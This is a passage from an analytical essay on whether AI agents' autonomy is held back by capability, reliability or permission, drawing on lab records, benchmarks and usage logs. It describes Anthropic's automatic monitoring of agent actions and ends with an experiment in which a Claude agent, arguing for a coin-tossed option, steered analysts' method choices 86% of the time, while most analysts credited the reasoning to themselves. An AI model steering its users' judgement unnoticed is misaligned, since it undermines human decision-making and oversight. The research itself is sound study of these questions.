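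Simple checks could catch some of the damage. A program could easily add up the amounts in the ledger before and after an edit, which would expose most changed figures, but a short story has no amounts to add up. Counting the entries would help less than it used to, because weaker models mostly deleted material, while the best models mostly keep it but introduce errors. A list of changed lines wouldn't help much when the edit was supposed to rearrange the whole document, and those edits went wrong most often.

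OpenAI's models improved from 14.7% to 71.5% in the 16 months between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. That is fast, though GPT-4o's low score makes it look faster. GPT-4.1, from spring 2025, had already reached 49.5%, and three of OpenAI's reasoning models, o1, o3 and GPT-5, scored within two points of that. OpenAI's models got much better at programming and mathematics between o1 and GPT-5, so this kind of reliability stayed about the same for a while as capability rose. Reliability then rose by 23 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4.

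### A separate barrier, a lag or an artefact

Serious failures have become much rarer, which is evidence against treating reliability as a separate barrier. On τ-bench, the weakest model broke rules in 64% of tasks, while one of the newest did so in 6%. In DELEGATE-52, large failures in the first round trip fell from 77% with GPT-4o to 14% with GPT-5.4. The Princeton results are flat partly because some scores start near their maximum or are high for agents that always fail.

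Reliability looks mostly like a part of capability that lags behind the rest. It stalled from o1 to GPT-5 and then improved, without any known change in what people allowed the models to do. It is highest in Python, where a program can check the results and developers have trained models hardest. Laban and colleagues suggest also training models on the 52 fields in their benchmark. If a developer did that and the scores rose sharply, it would be strong evidence that reliability is a skill developers have neglected. If the scores rose only on the edits in the benchmark, the case that reliability is a barrier separate from capability would be stronger.

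The exception so far is agents' ability to recognise their own failures, which has not improved with accuracy on GAIA. An office needs agents to have this ability so it can decide which work to check. Newer models may be better at it than those tested. As of late November 2026, the most recent models on the tracker were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the DELEGATE-52 study included no models from after March 2026.

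Even a lag could keep people involved for a long time. An agent that is just reliable enough to book $500 flights unchecked would have to fail 200 times less often before it could sign $100,000 contracts unchecked. That would take about four years if failures kept falling as fast as first-round failures did from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, or about eight at the slower pace since GPT-4.1. Both figures are rough extrapolations from a few models on one test, and good automatic checks could shorten the wait considerably.

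## Records from AI laboratories of how much agents finish alone

The laboratories that build AI models have hardly any of the reasons an ordinary company may have for keeping people in charge of its agents, such as an older model, a small budget, staff who have never tried handing over a whole job, or lawyers who forbid it. Laboratory researchers get new systems before customers do, know how they tend to fail, and run them on a scale few customers could pay for. OpenAI valued its median researcher's use of coding agents in October 2026 at $2,400 a day, based on the prices it charges outsiders.

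If researchers at an AI laboratory still have to correct an agent halfway through a job, the most likely reason is that the agent would otherwise fail. That makes the laboratories' records unusually good evidence on whether autonomy depends on anything besides capability and reliability. But the companies compile these records about their own products and choose what to publish.

### How OpenAI counted successes

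OpenAI's September 2026 report covers tasks that its researchers gave coding agents between January and July. An AI classifier judged from the records whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain and any point on its chart based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

The exclusions probably tilt the sample towards tasks whose results can be checked. A record usually shows whether a script ran, but it may take months to learn whether an agent picked the right experiment. OpenAI also uses "researcher" broadly, to include people who build infrastructure or manage projects, so much of this work is ordinary engineering.

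In November OpenAI updated its method and extended the series to October. It estimated that agents working alone succeeded at 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

People helped agents finish some of the other tasks. In the September study, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. If the same was true under November's method, the 13% that agents finished alone in March would have been less than half of all successes, and human help would have more than doubled the number of long tasks completed. The published figure includes both cases where a researcher rescued a failing agent and cases where the researcher changed their mind about what they wanted, so some of these agents might have managed alone.

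OpenAI announced in the same report that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It described this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The success rates fit that claim only if "under human direction" includes a lot of steering.

### Better at watching than at building

The averages combine kinds of work with very different completion rates. OpenAI published rates for three tasks at the start of its November report, and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives three more, for August to October. A Russian article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), adds rates for technical questions and for building environments. Some categories are broader than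 others and may overlap.

| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users) | 25% |

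Agents did best on work where they were used most like tools. When an agent answers a technical question, the person who asked decides what to do with the answer, and when it monitors a run, it mostly has to notice and report. Agents did much worse when they had to change a complicated system and leave it working.

The table fits poorly with the idea that agents master checkable tasks first, since serving code has the lowest rate even though engineers can test it. One possible explanation is that tests help an agent only if they cover what matters, and code that serves a very large model has to be fast and stable as well as correct. Another is that the classifier judged status updates more leniently than software.

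Most research needs several of these kinds of work in a row. An agent might have to build some infrastructure, launch a training run, monitor it and analyse the results. If the steps were independent, the rates in the table would give it about a 7% chance of completing all four, or about 20% if a person launched the run. Coey argues in *On Jaggedness* that a single weak step is enough to make a system a poor agent, and expects people to design new sequences of work that avoid the weak steps. Such redesign could increase autonomy in a laboratory before the models improve.

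Researchers rarely let agents decide what to work on. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of activity, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. This measure understates planning because OpenAI counted tokens, and a decision to abandon an experiment takes one sentence while the experiment's code takes thousands of lines. But interviews support the same conclusion. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026), the researchers who handle pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, credited people with every central idea they identified in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

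Two months later, they described working out some ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with OpenAI's Codex. One researcher's idea started to work well only after Codex suggested a change. But for both models, colleagues in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named.

### Why use grew elevenfold when success only doubled

By October, the average OpenAI researcher was running agents for 5.7 eight-hour workdays every calendar day, eleven times as much as in May. That is about 40 agent workdays a week, or eight hours of agent time for every hour of the researcher's own five-day week. A researcher who did nothing but supervise would have only seven and a half minutes for each hour of agent work, which is too little to direct it step by step.

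Researchers can save time by delegating to agents that fail at more than half of their longer tasks, because they can throw away failed attempts. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, and describing it to an agent and checking the result would take 30 minutes. At March's success rate of 23%, delegating would save 41 minutes of work on average, or 11 minutes after subtracting the 30 spent on describing and checking. At October's 46%, the net saving would be 53 minutes. Doubling the success rate therefore gives almost five times the net saving, which could explain much of the surge in use.

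The calculation holds only if checking is quick and catches the failures. OpenAI's researchers complained about "AI slop" that needs close review before anyone builds on it, and TechRadar reports that seemingly complete assignments could contain mistakes that took substantial work to correct. If checking took 90 minutes instead of 30, delegating the three-hour task would lose time even at a 46% success rate. Long runtimes are also weak evidence of useful work, because an agent that runs all night without making progress still adds to the total.

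Staff say they value the agents highly. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a survey of 101 people in which the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer to a separate question about computing power was 30%. In another internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model.

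Respondents did not actually have to give up a colleague, and such surveys have a poor record. METR (2026) judged that a staff survey cited in an Anthropic risk report provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and partly because earlier METR research had found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Even if the answers are sincere, they are about how useful agents are, and an assistant can be more useful than a colleague but still need to be told what to do next.

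### What "leads" means at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates how much of the company's whole research effort AI carries out, whereas OpenAI measures how often agents succeed at the tasks they receive. A laboratory that gave agents only a few easy tasks could score high on OpenAI's measure and low on Anthropic's.

The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Anthropic assigns levels to its research and development work using Slack messages and other internal documents. It weights each task by the human working time involved and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. By this estimate, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

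"Leads" is level AL4. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* defines it as the level where the AI can do most of a task itself after a broad instruction, with a person supervising. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude diagnoses a broken data pipeline, repairs and tests it, and then asks an engineer whether to deploy the fix. On the scale by Feng and colleagues, that engineer is an approver. At AL3, the AI does large chunks of a task under close human direction, and more than 90% of the work is at that level or above. Anthropic found that no measured part of its research was at AL5.

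So in August the most common arrangement at Anthropic was still a person closely directing an AI, although the share of work that Claude led had grown very quickly. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by the middle of 2027 and automation is plausibly near complete by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the last tasks will be no harder to hand over than the first, but OpenAI's figures for serving code and planning give some reason to doubt that assumption. The company's expectation that AI will take over the work may also make raters, human or model, quicker to call a task AI-led.

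Anthropic increasingly uses software to supervise its AI agents. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform in August. An automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect. It made more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one action in 47,000, or over 21,000 in all. A second system reviewed records afterwards, flagged some 100,000 a week for further automatic checks, and passed about 50 a week on to people. Engineers also review their own agents' work, but no one could approve a billion decisions individually, so at that scale people have to supervise by reviewing results and responding to alarms.

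### Twice the pace, with people still involved

METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October, to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The main conclusion of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

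The estimate comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 with other methods, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

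Staff told METR that the speed-up came mainly from AI assisting people, not from fully autonomous work. METR concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life" that this might come soon. If METR is right, a laboratory can double its pace of progress while people still direct the work, so economic pressure to use AI doesn't always create pressure for autonomy, at least at first.

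The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated those informal polls as very weak evidence. The rating could still be right even if the work as a whole sped up much less. By Amdahl's law, making people 12 times as fast at about half of the work, and no faster at the rest, speeds up the whole by 1.9 times. The other half, such as waiting for experiments to finish or deciding what to try, would limit the overall speed.

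Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that what drives the speed-up is commercially sensitive and that publishing it would risk showing others how to achieve it. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs, but their analysis doesn't establish how much AI contributed.

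### Sixteen minutes and nine minutes

Benchmarks suggest that agents can work alone for far longer than these records indicate. Ramez Naam tried to measure the difference in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. Naam used OpenAI's two reports and a similar chart, covering a single period, that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini Argon model. Naam calculated that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and nine minutes long at Google.

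Naam compared them with the 80% horizons that the rule of five Epoch index points per doubling predicts for the same models. The predictions were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. The original *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, was off by a factor of more than 100. Naam also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied, so the gap was widening.

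OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check of Naam's 16-minute figure, because two rates are enough to draw METR's curve. If the two groups of tasks are treated as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long (the geometric midpoints), October's rates of 46% and 35% give a curve that crosses 80% at about 16 minutes. The match is partly luck, because Naam's figure includes an upward adjustment for faulty requests and this one doesn't.

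The same curve crosses 50% success at about 2.2 hours. METR's November figure for the best public models is 27 hours, about 12 times as long, which is a much smaller gap than at 80% success.

Growth in the time horizon also depends on the success rate used. In March the curve crossed 50% at about 51 minutes and 80% at about 13. By October the 50% horizon had grown to 2.6 times as long, doubling about every five months, not far behind METR's 3.6, while the 80% horizon had barely changed. Agents were completing many more long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones, as we would expect if reliability were a separate barrier. But both 80% figures are extrapolated far outside the range of the four success rates used to estimate them, and several more ordinary explanations could produce the same pattern.

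### Could the gap be an artefact?

An hour of human time may not represent the same amount of work in the two measures. METR times skilled people who are new to a project, whereas a researcher at OpenAI often knows the code already. Naam cites estimates that an expert in a particular field could be up to ten times faster than METR's generalists. If OpenAI's estimates of human time assume an expert, a 16-minute task there could take one of METR's contractors up to 160 minutes. A tenfold adjustment would close nearly all of the gap at 50% success and reduce the 33-fold gap at 80% to about threefold. But ten is the top of the range, and a threefold adjustment would leave most of both gaps.

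Some requests are impossible, or too vague for anyone to complete. METR removes such tasks from its tests, but researchers make such requests every day. Including them lowers horizons most at high success rates. If one request in five can't be completed, a perfect agent succeeds 80% of the time, and a very good but imperfect one stays below 80% at every task length. The table repeats the calculation from OpenAI's four rates with these requests excluded, assuming they made up the same fixed share in both months.

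| Share of hopeless requests | 80% horizon in March | 80% horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 min | 16 min | 19 months |
| 10% | 15 min | 26 min | 9 months |
| 20% | 19 min | 44 min | 6 months |
| 30% | 25 min | 77 min | 4 months |

The apparent stall in reliability depends heavily on what share of requests were hopeless, which nobody has published. If none were, dependable work barely improved in seven months, but if three in ten were, it improved almost as fast as METR's benchmark. Naam found that allowing for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks, and for faults in the software that agents use, changed the overall conclusions little. That is plausible for the conclusion that a gap exists, but much less so for the estimate of how fast it is growing.

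Naam's comparison implies a benchmark horizon of nearly nine hours at 80% success. Together, the two explanations would almost close the gap if 20% of requests were hopeless and experts were ten times as fast as generalists. If 10% were hopeless and experts were three times as fast, a roughly sevenfold gap would remain. The second pair of assumptions seems more realistic, since few people who use agents all day would keep sending them hopeless requests a fifth of the time.

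An experienced colleague who got an unclear request would ask a question or guess correctly from context. If an agent does neither, the failure is partly its own, and leaving such requests out of the measurement makes the agent look more ready for autonomy than it is.

Researchers also change what they delegate, and OpenAI warned that this may account for part of the rise from 23% to 46%. Suppose a team delegated only serving code and the monitoring of runs, at the success rates OpenAI reports. If monitoring grew from a fifth of its requests to half, its overall success rate would rise from 36% to 52% without any improvement in the agents. Monitoring and technical help, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates, did grow notably between January and August, according to the September report. It isn't clear how much of that growth was in tasks of two hours or more.

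The mix of tasks could also have shifted toward harder ones. People who see an agent succeed tend to give it harder tasks next, and OpenAI reports that delegation of higher-level and longer tasks was becoming more common. Harder tasks of the same length would hold down the success rate and hide some of the progress.

An experiment can avoid the problem by giving everyone the same task. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave participants eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model, and randomly assigned them to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. So better models do help when the task stays the same. But the pilot used a single task with a clear numerical goal, and it measured people working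 with AI, so it can't show how much of OpenAI's rise in unassisted success was real.

### Delegation ahead of reliability

Researchers at the laboratories hand over huge amounts of work to agents that fail at more than half of the longer tasks, and they step in when something goes wrong. This indicates that permission is not the main barrier there. Where experts can easily discard a bad result, they delegate work to agents that are still unreliable, but agents have to become reliable before they can work without a person.

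The rest of Naam's gap, after the adjustments, probably comes from a lack of abilities that benchmarks don't measure well, such as finding out what a request means, working inside a huge and changing body of code, or noticing that a finished job is wrong. Whether this is a barrier separate from capability depends largely on how capability is defined. Because benchmark scores don't capture these abilities well, a forecast that converts the scores directly into hours of unsupervised work will predict autonomy much too early.

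The 33-fold gap between what agents do at OpenAI and what benchmarks now suggest they can do could still be a lag of only a year or two. The gap is about five doublings. Agents at OpenAI would reach the level benchmarks now suggest in about 18 months at METR's pace of 3.6 months per doubling, or in two and a half years at six months per doubling. If dependable work doubles only every 19 months, it would take about eight years. OpenAI could narrow that range considerably by publishing how often its own experts would have failed at the same requests.

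Permission matters more for decisions about direction. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system, and in Anthropic's example the engineer decides whether the repaired pipeline goes live. For now, the agents' limited ability could explain much of this, since researchers at OpenAI think agents are worse than people at judging which ideas deserve attention. One of them had "no confidence" that people would keep their edge in ideas for long. If people lose that edge and still make these decisions, this will be the laboratories' first clear case of a limit that doesn't depend on the agents' ability.

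## Usage records of how much work people hand over

Most people who use agents have smaller budgets than a laboratory's researchers and know less about what the newest models can do. The companies that sell agents log what these customers do with them, so they can measure delegation directly instead of asking people how much they would accept. But the logs cover only the people who chose the product and the requests they made. They omit jobs that people didn't give to an agent because they expected it to fail, weren't allowed to hand them over, or never thought of trying.

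### Forty-five seconds and forty-five minutes

Anthropic based its argument for a deployment overhang mainly on records from Claude Code. It measured how long the agent worked in each turn, which ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between late September 2025 and early January 2026.

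Nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed about the same, so the growth came almost entirely from the longest 1% of turns. Although these turns are rare, they matter because one 45-minute turn runs as long as 60 median ones.

Anthropic gave three reasons for thinking that its models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. The longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping whenever a new model came out. Among Anthropic's own staff, success on the hardest tasks doubled from August to December 2025, while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Finally, the 99.9th-percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes, while METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon at nearly five hours.

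Anthropic warns that the last two figures aren't directly comparable, because METR's measures how long a person would take to do the task and the 42 minutes is how long the agent ran. An agent that worked seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in 43 minutes, which would leave no gap between the figures.

Improvement in the models would explain the staff figures more simply and at least as well, since a better model succeeds more often and needs fewer corrections. The figures would be evidence of an overhang if interventions had fallen while the model stayed the same and the success rate had not dropped.

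### Can a smooth trend rule out better models?

Turn lengths kept rising steadily even though Opus 4.5 came out in the middle of the period. Anthropic reasons that if autonomy depended purely on capability, turn lengths would have jumped at each launch.

The speed of the rise, though, suggests that users were not catching up with abilities the models already had. If they had been, we would expect turns to lengthen faster than the models improved. Turns grew from 25 to 45 minutes in a little over three months, a rate of doubling about every four months, which is roughly how fast METR's time horizons were growing. The comparison is loose, because a faster model can do the same job in a shorter turn.

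A jump in ability can also produce a smooth line if users discover it at different times. One programmer tries the new model on a big job the day it appears, and another waits until a colleague recommends it a month later. Some ability goes unused for those weeks only because people don't yet know what the model can do, which is different from a lasting limit on what they will permit. Anthropic was also improving Claude Code every day, and better software around the same model makes the whole system more capable.

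After mid-January, the longest turns became somewhat shorter, most likely because of a change in who was using the product and for what. The user base doubled between January and mid-February, and Anthropic suspects that people also returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. If new users doubled the number of turns and all of theirs were short, the 99.9th percentile would fall to what used to be the 99.8th, even if existing users changed nothing. The user base was also growing in the autumn, which should have held the 99.9th percentile down, so the earlier rise was probably real, though holiday projects could have inflated its last few weeks.

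The smooth trend therefore shows that people don't change how they work as soon as a model comes out, but it is only weak evidence about how much ability was going unused. Measuring that would require an experiment that removed approval prompts for a random group of users, kept the model and the kind of work the same, and counted the extra failures.

### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

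People with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without approving any actions in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Users don't need a new model to switch off the default approval prompts, so the increase looks like better evidence that habit and trust limit autonomy.

But the two groups differ in more than experience. Anthropic included only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to turn off the prompts from the start. They were also using newer models by then, and their group excludes people who gave up after a bad experience before reaching 750 sessions.

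Experienced users also interrupted more, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this to mean that beginners check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also have been giving the agent harder jobs, which would need more correction whoever was supervising.

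The reasons for stopping suggest that only a small share of stops were about permission. When Claude Code stopped by itself, it most often did so to offer a choice between approaches (35%) or to collect diagnostic information such as test results (21%). It stopped because it lacked a password or other access in 12% of cases, and to get approval in 11%. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%). An agent with unlimited permission would still have had to ask many of these questions or guess the answers.

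Anthropic sampled nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built on its models, and Claude classified each action using the surrounding text. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the actions, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible. When Anthropic's staff checked the classifications, they found that Claude had sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, but was nearly always right when it reported no involvement. The 73% is therefore an upper bound, and at least a quarter of the actions had no visible human involvement. Some customers may have reviewed the results later, where Anthropic could not observe it.

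The sample consists of individual actions, so one programming job with 500 edits outweighs a hundred three-step jobs. Software engineering made up almost half of the actions. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic's main explanation is that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

### Asking for a day's work

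In OpenAI's *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), Johnston, Holtz and colleagues had a language model read requests to Codex and estimate how long an experienced person would need for each. In December 2025, 35.4% of individual users made at least one request estimated to take a person more than an hour, and 2.1% made one estimated to take more than eight hours. By May 2026, those shares had risen to 70.2% and 25.6%. OpenAI's summary of the paper, *How agents are transforming work* (2026), also reports that 80.6% of users made a request estimated to take more than 30 minutes.

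The sample was 0.1% of personal accounts, all belonging to people who let OpenAI train models on their data. It included no business customers. OpenAI calls the time thresholds directional, not exact.

The percentages also include every user who made at least one large request in a month. If three in 1,000 requests are eight-hour jobs, somebody who sends 100 requests has about a 26% chance of including one. The shares would therefore have risen if people had simply used Codex more.

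More use can't explain all of the growth, however. If the mix of requests had stayed the same, users would have needed to send about 2.8 times as many to raise the one-hour share from 35.4% to 70.2%. That increase would have raised the eight-hour share only to about 6%, but it reached 25.6%. This estimate wrongly treats all users as alike, but the gap is large enough to suggest that people started asking for bigger jobs.

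Johnston and colleagues don't report how often Codex completed requests for a day's work, and agents working alone inside OpenAI succeeded at only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October. The first message in a conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to ask for over an hour's work. People seem to hand over a large piece of work at the start and then refine it over the rest of the conversation.

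The number of Codex users grew fastest among people who weren't developers. From August 2025 to early June 2026, their number rose 137-fold on personal accounts and 189-fold in organisations. Both groups started very small because Codex began as a coding product. OpenAI also opened it to free accounts and launched desktop apps during this period, so better models were only one of several reasons why non-developers might have started using it.

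### The same agent in three kinds of workplace

Johnston and colleagues argue that if adoption depended only on what a model can do, people would use it in similar ways wherever it was available. They compared three groups in the days and weeks before 11 June 2026.

| | Personal accounts | Organisations | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users who used Codex in the past 28 days | Under 1% | 17.3% | Almost all |
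| Codex's share of all text generated by Codex and ChatGPT | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once in a week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |
| Codex users who used saved instructions for repeated work in a week | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

Measuring by the amount of text overstates how far people have moved to agents, because an agent produces much more text than a chatbot does. In the organisations where OpenAI could see job titles, Codex produced 17.6% of all the text that legal staff generated but only 1.9% of the average legal user's text, because a few heavy users accounted for most of the Codex output.

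Part of the difference between the columns must come from something other than the model. OpenAI's staff have no usage limits, they have training sessions, and their managers want them to use agents. They also chose to work at an AI company, and many of their jobs are close to the work Codex was built for.

The change within the company is more convincing evidence because the staff and their jobs stayed much the same. In January, the legal and recruiting departments hardly used Codex. By early April it produced about 20% of their text, and within a month the share had reached roughly 75%. A company-wide effort to adopt Codex was under way at the time. The software was also improving, but it is hard to believe that this alone explains an almost fourfold rise in a month.

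This is some of the best evidence in the usage records that people can leave an agent's abilities unused for reasons unrelated to its performance. It also suggests that the obstacle can disappear quickly. But it concerns the choice of an agent over a chatbot, which is only a first step towards autonomy, since a lawyer can use Codex for everything and still read each line it writes.

The third row of the table is more informative about supervision, because someone running five agents at once can't watch all of their work, as they could with one. At some point in the week, 28.6% of OpenAI's staff ran at least five at once, while about two-thirds of outside users never ran more than one.

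### What people ask a browser agent to do

Coding work is unusually easy to check, so it may be a poor guide to how people will use agents elsewhere. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) used hundreds of millions of queries from July to October 2025 to study Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent made by the search company Perplexity. The study counted a query as agentic only if the agent took control of the browser or acted in another application, such as email.

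Personal matters accounted for 55% of agentic queries, professional work for 30% and education for 16%. The most common task was help with course exercises, at 9%. None of the ten most common tasks involved buying, booking or sending anything. People mostly had the agent search for products or research, summarise what it found, edit documents and change account settings. Of the queries about flights, 93% included a flight search, which a tool could also have done. Many of these users therefore had an agent but used it only for roughly what the Lisbon traveller's tool does.

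Comet's users were not typical. People who had access on the first day made up 4.3% of users but sent 18.9% of the agentic queries. The sample left out business accounts and the rare queries that triggered several separate calls to the browser or other software. Some of those queries may have been larger jobs. Yang and colleagues warn that their results don't show the balance between automation and assistance, because someone may give the agent only part of a task. The Indian Express adds that the study couldn't show what people were unwilling to hand over.

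The amount of autonomy recorded also depends on the product. Staufer and colleagues found that Comet works on its own once a user starts it, whereas OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before sensitive operations. The same cautious person would therefore appear to trust the agent more in Comet's logs than in ChatGPT Agent's.

A later study, *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026), came close to isolating this effect by comparing cases in which the same person had sent almost identical opening requests to Perplexity's search assistant and to its newer agent, Computer. The agent worked for an average of 26 minutes per session, and the search assistant for 33 seconds. So at least some people will accept a long unsupervised run when a product offers one. However, these users were early adopters, and the comparison covers only requests that somebody might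 also put to a search engine.

Yang, in an essay also called *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, reports that Computer paused for the user in 38% of sessions, most often for approval. Users stopped it in 3.7% of sessions, slightly more than the 3.4% for the search assistant. Yang concludes that people largely trust the agent to finish. That may be right, but users who aren't watching don't interrupt either. The pauses also gave users regular chances to redirect the agent without stopping it.

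The personal agents of autumn 2026 require users to trust them more than Comet did. Adevărul's *Agenții de inteligență artificială nu mai așteaptă instrucțiuni* draws on Ethan Mollick, a management professor at the University of Pennsylvania, to describe them. Meta's Muse had reached first place in Apple's App Store, and OpenAI had released a rival called Dots. These agents get access to a user's computer and accounts, including email and financial documents, and can start conversations themselves. Muse identified one of Mollick's flight vouchers that was about to expire and, when he asked, contacted the airline to extend it.

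First place in an app store shows that many people want to try a personal agent, but not how many connect their bank account or how often they let the agent act without asking. The companies don't appear to have published figures on either. Records from outside the United States are also scarce. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) notes that existing research relies mainly on American platforms and has little evidence from Chinese ones.

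### People choose what to do, agents choose how

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined who makes the decisions in Claude Code sessions, which running times and approval rates don't show. It covered about 400,000 sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

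In a typical session of about four turns, Claude took around ten actions after each message from the user. Users were far from directing every step, but they did not fully delegate the work either. When Claude made most of the planning decisions, it took about 16 actions per turn.

Experienced users interrupt 9% of turns, so they would interrupt about 31% of four-turn sessions if interruptions are independent. That is about eight times the rate at which Perplexity's users stopped Computer. The two rates measure different things, but programmers seem to watch their agents more closely than people who have requested a research report. Programmers can also see sooner that something has gone wrong.

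The study covers only interactive sessions, so it excludes the most autonomous work, in which nobody exchanges messages with the agent as it runs. Anthropic acknowledges that this non-interactive use is a substantial share of activity. The 70% figure therefore describes how people divide decisions with an agent when they are present, and does not measure how often they are present.

People who knew more about the subject delegated more. A message from a novice led to about five actions and 600 words of output, while one from an expert led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. The difference in actions remained when Anthropic compared similar work of similar value. Novices' sessions ended in success that could be verified from the records 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for people with at least intermediate knowledge. Knowing how to program mattered less. In sessions that produced code,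 people in software jobs had verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else.

An agent's autonomy may therefore depend partly on how well its user can describe a job and recognise a good result. This skill is separate from permission and largely separate from the model's capability, although a more capable agent could ask a novice better questions. The evidence is somewhat circular, because Claude judged each user's expertise from the same transcript, partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. A user could therefore have looked like a novice because the session went badly.

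### Fifty analysts and a coin toss

If an agent proposes the options and argues for one of them, people who make 70% of the planning decisions may only be confirming the agent's choices. Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin, researchers at Anthropic, published an experiment on this in October 2026.

According to the Romanian news agency Mediafax, 50 analysts with experience in causal inference (working out from data what causes what) used Claude Code to advise a fictional farm cooperative on whether to expand an advisory programme for its members. They made four choices of method, each between two reasonable options. One, according to The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*, was whether to measure productivity by harvest per hectare or by harvest per unit of cost.

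A coin toss decided which option each analyst's agent would favour, and the analysts didn't know this. The agent had to argue for its option without misrepresenting the data, and to back down if the evidence went against it.

The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. If the agent had no influence, the figure should have been about 50%, since the coin was as likely to pick an analyst's own preference as the alternative. If some choices simply followed the agent and the rest were independent of it, about 72% followed the agent. The other 28% would have matched the agent's option half the time by chance, which adds 14 percentage points and brings the total to 86%.

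Analysts who had stated a preference before the agent argued its case switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed and in 6% when it agreed. Afterwards, 77% of the analysts used the agent's arguments to explain at least one choice, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned where the arguments came from. About half of those who answered a final questionnaire thought the recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's.

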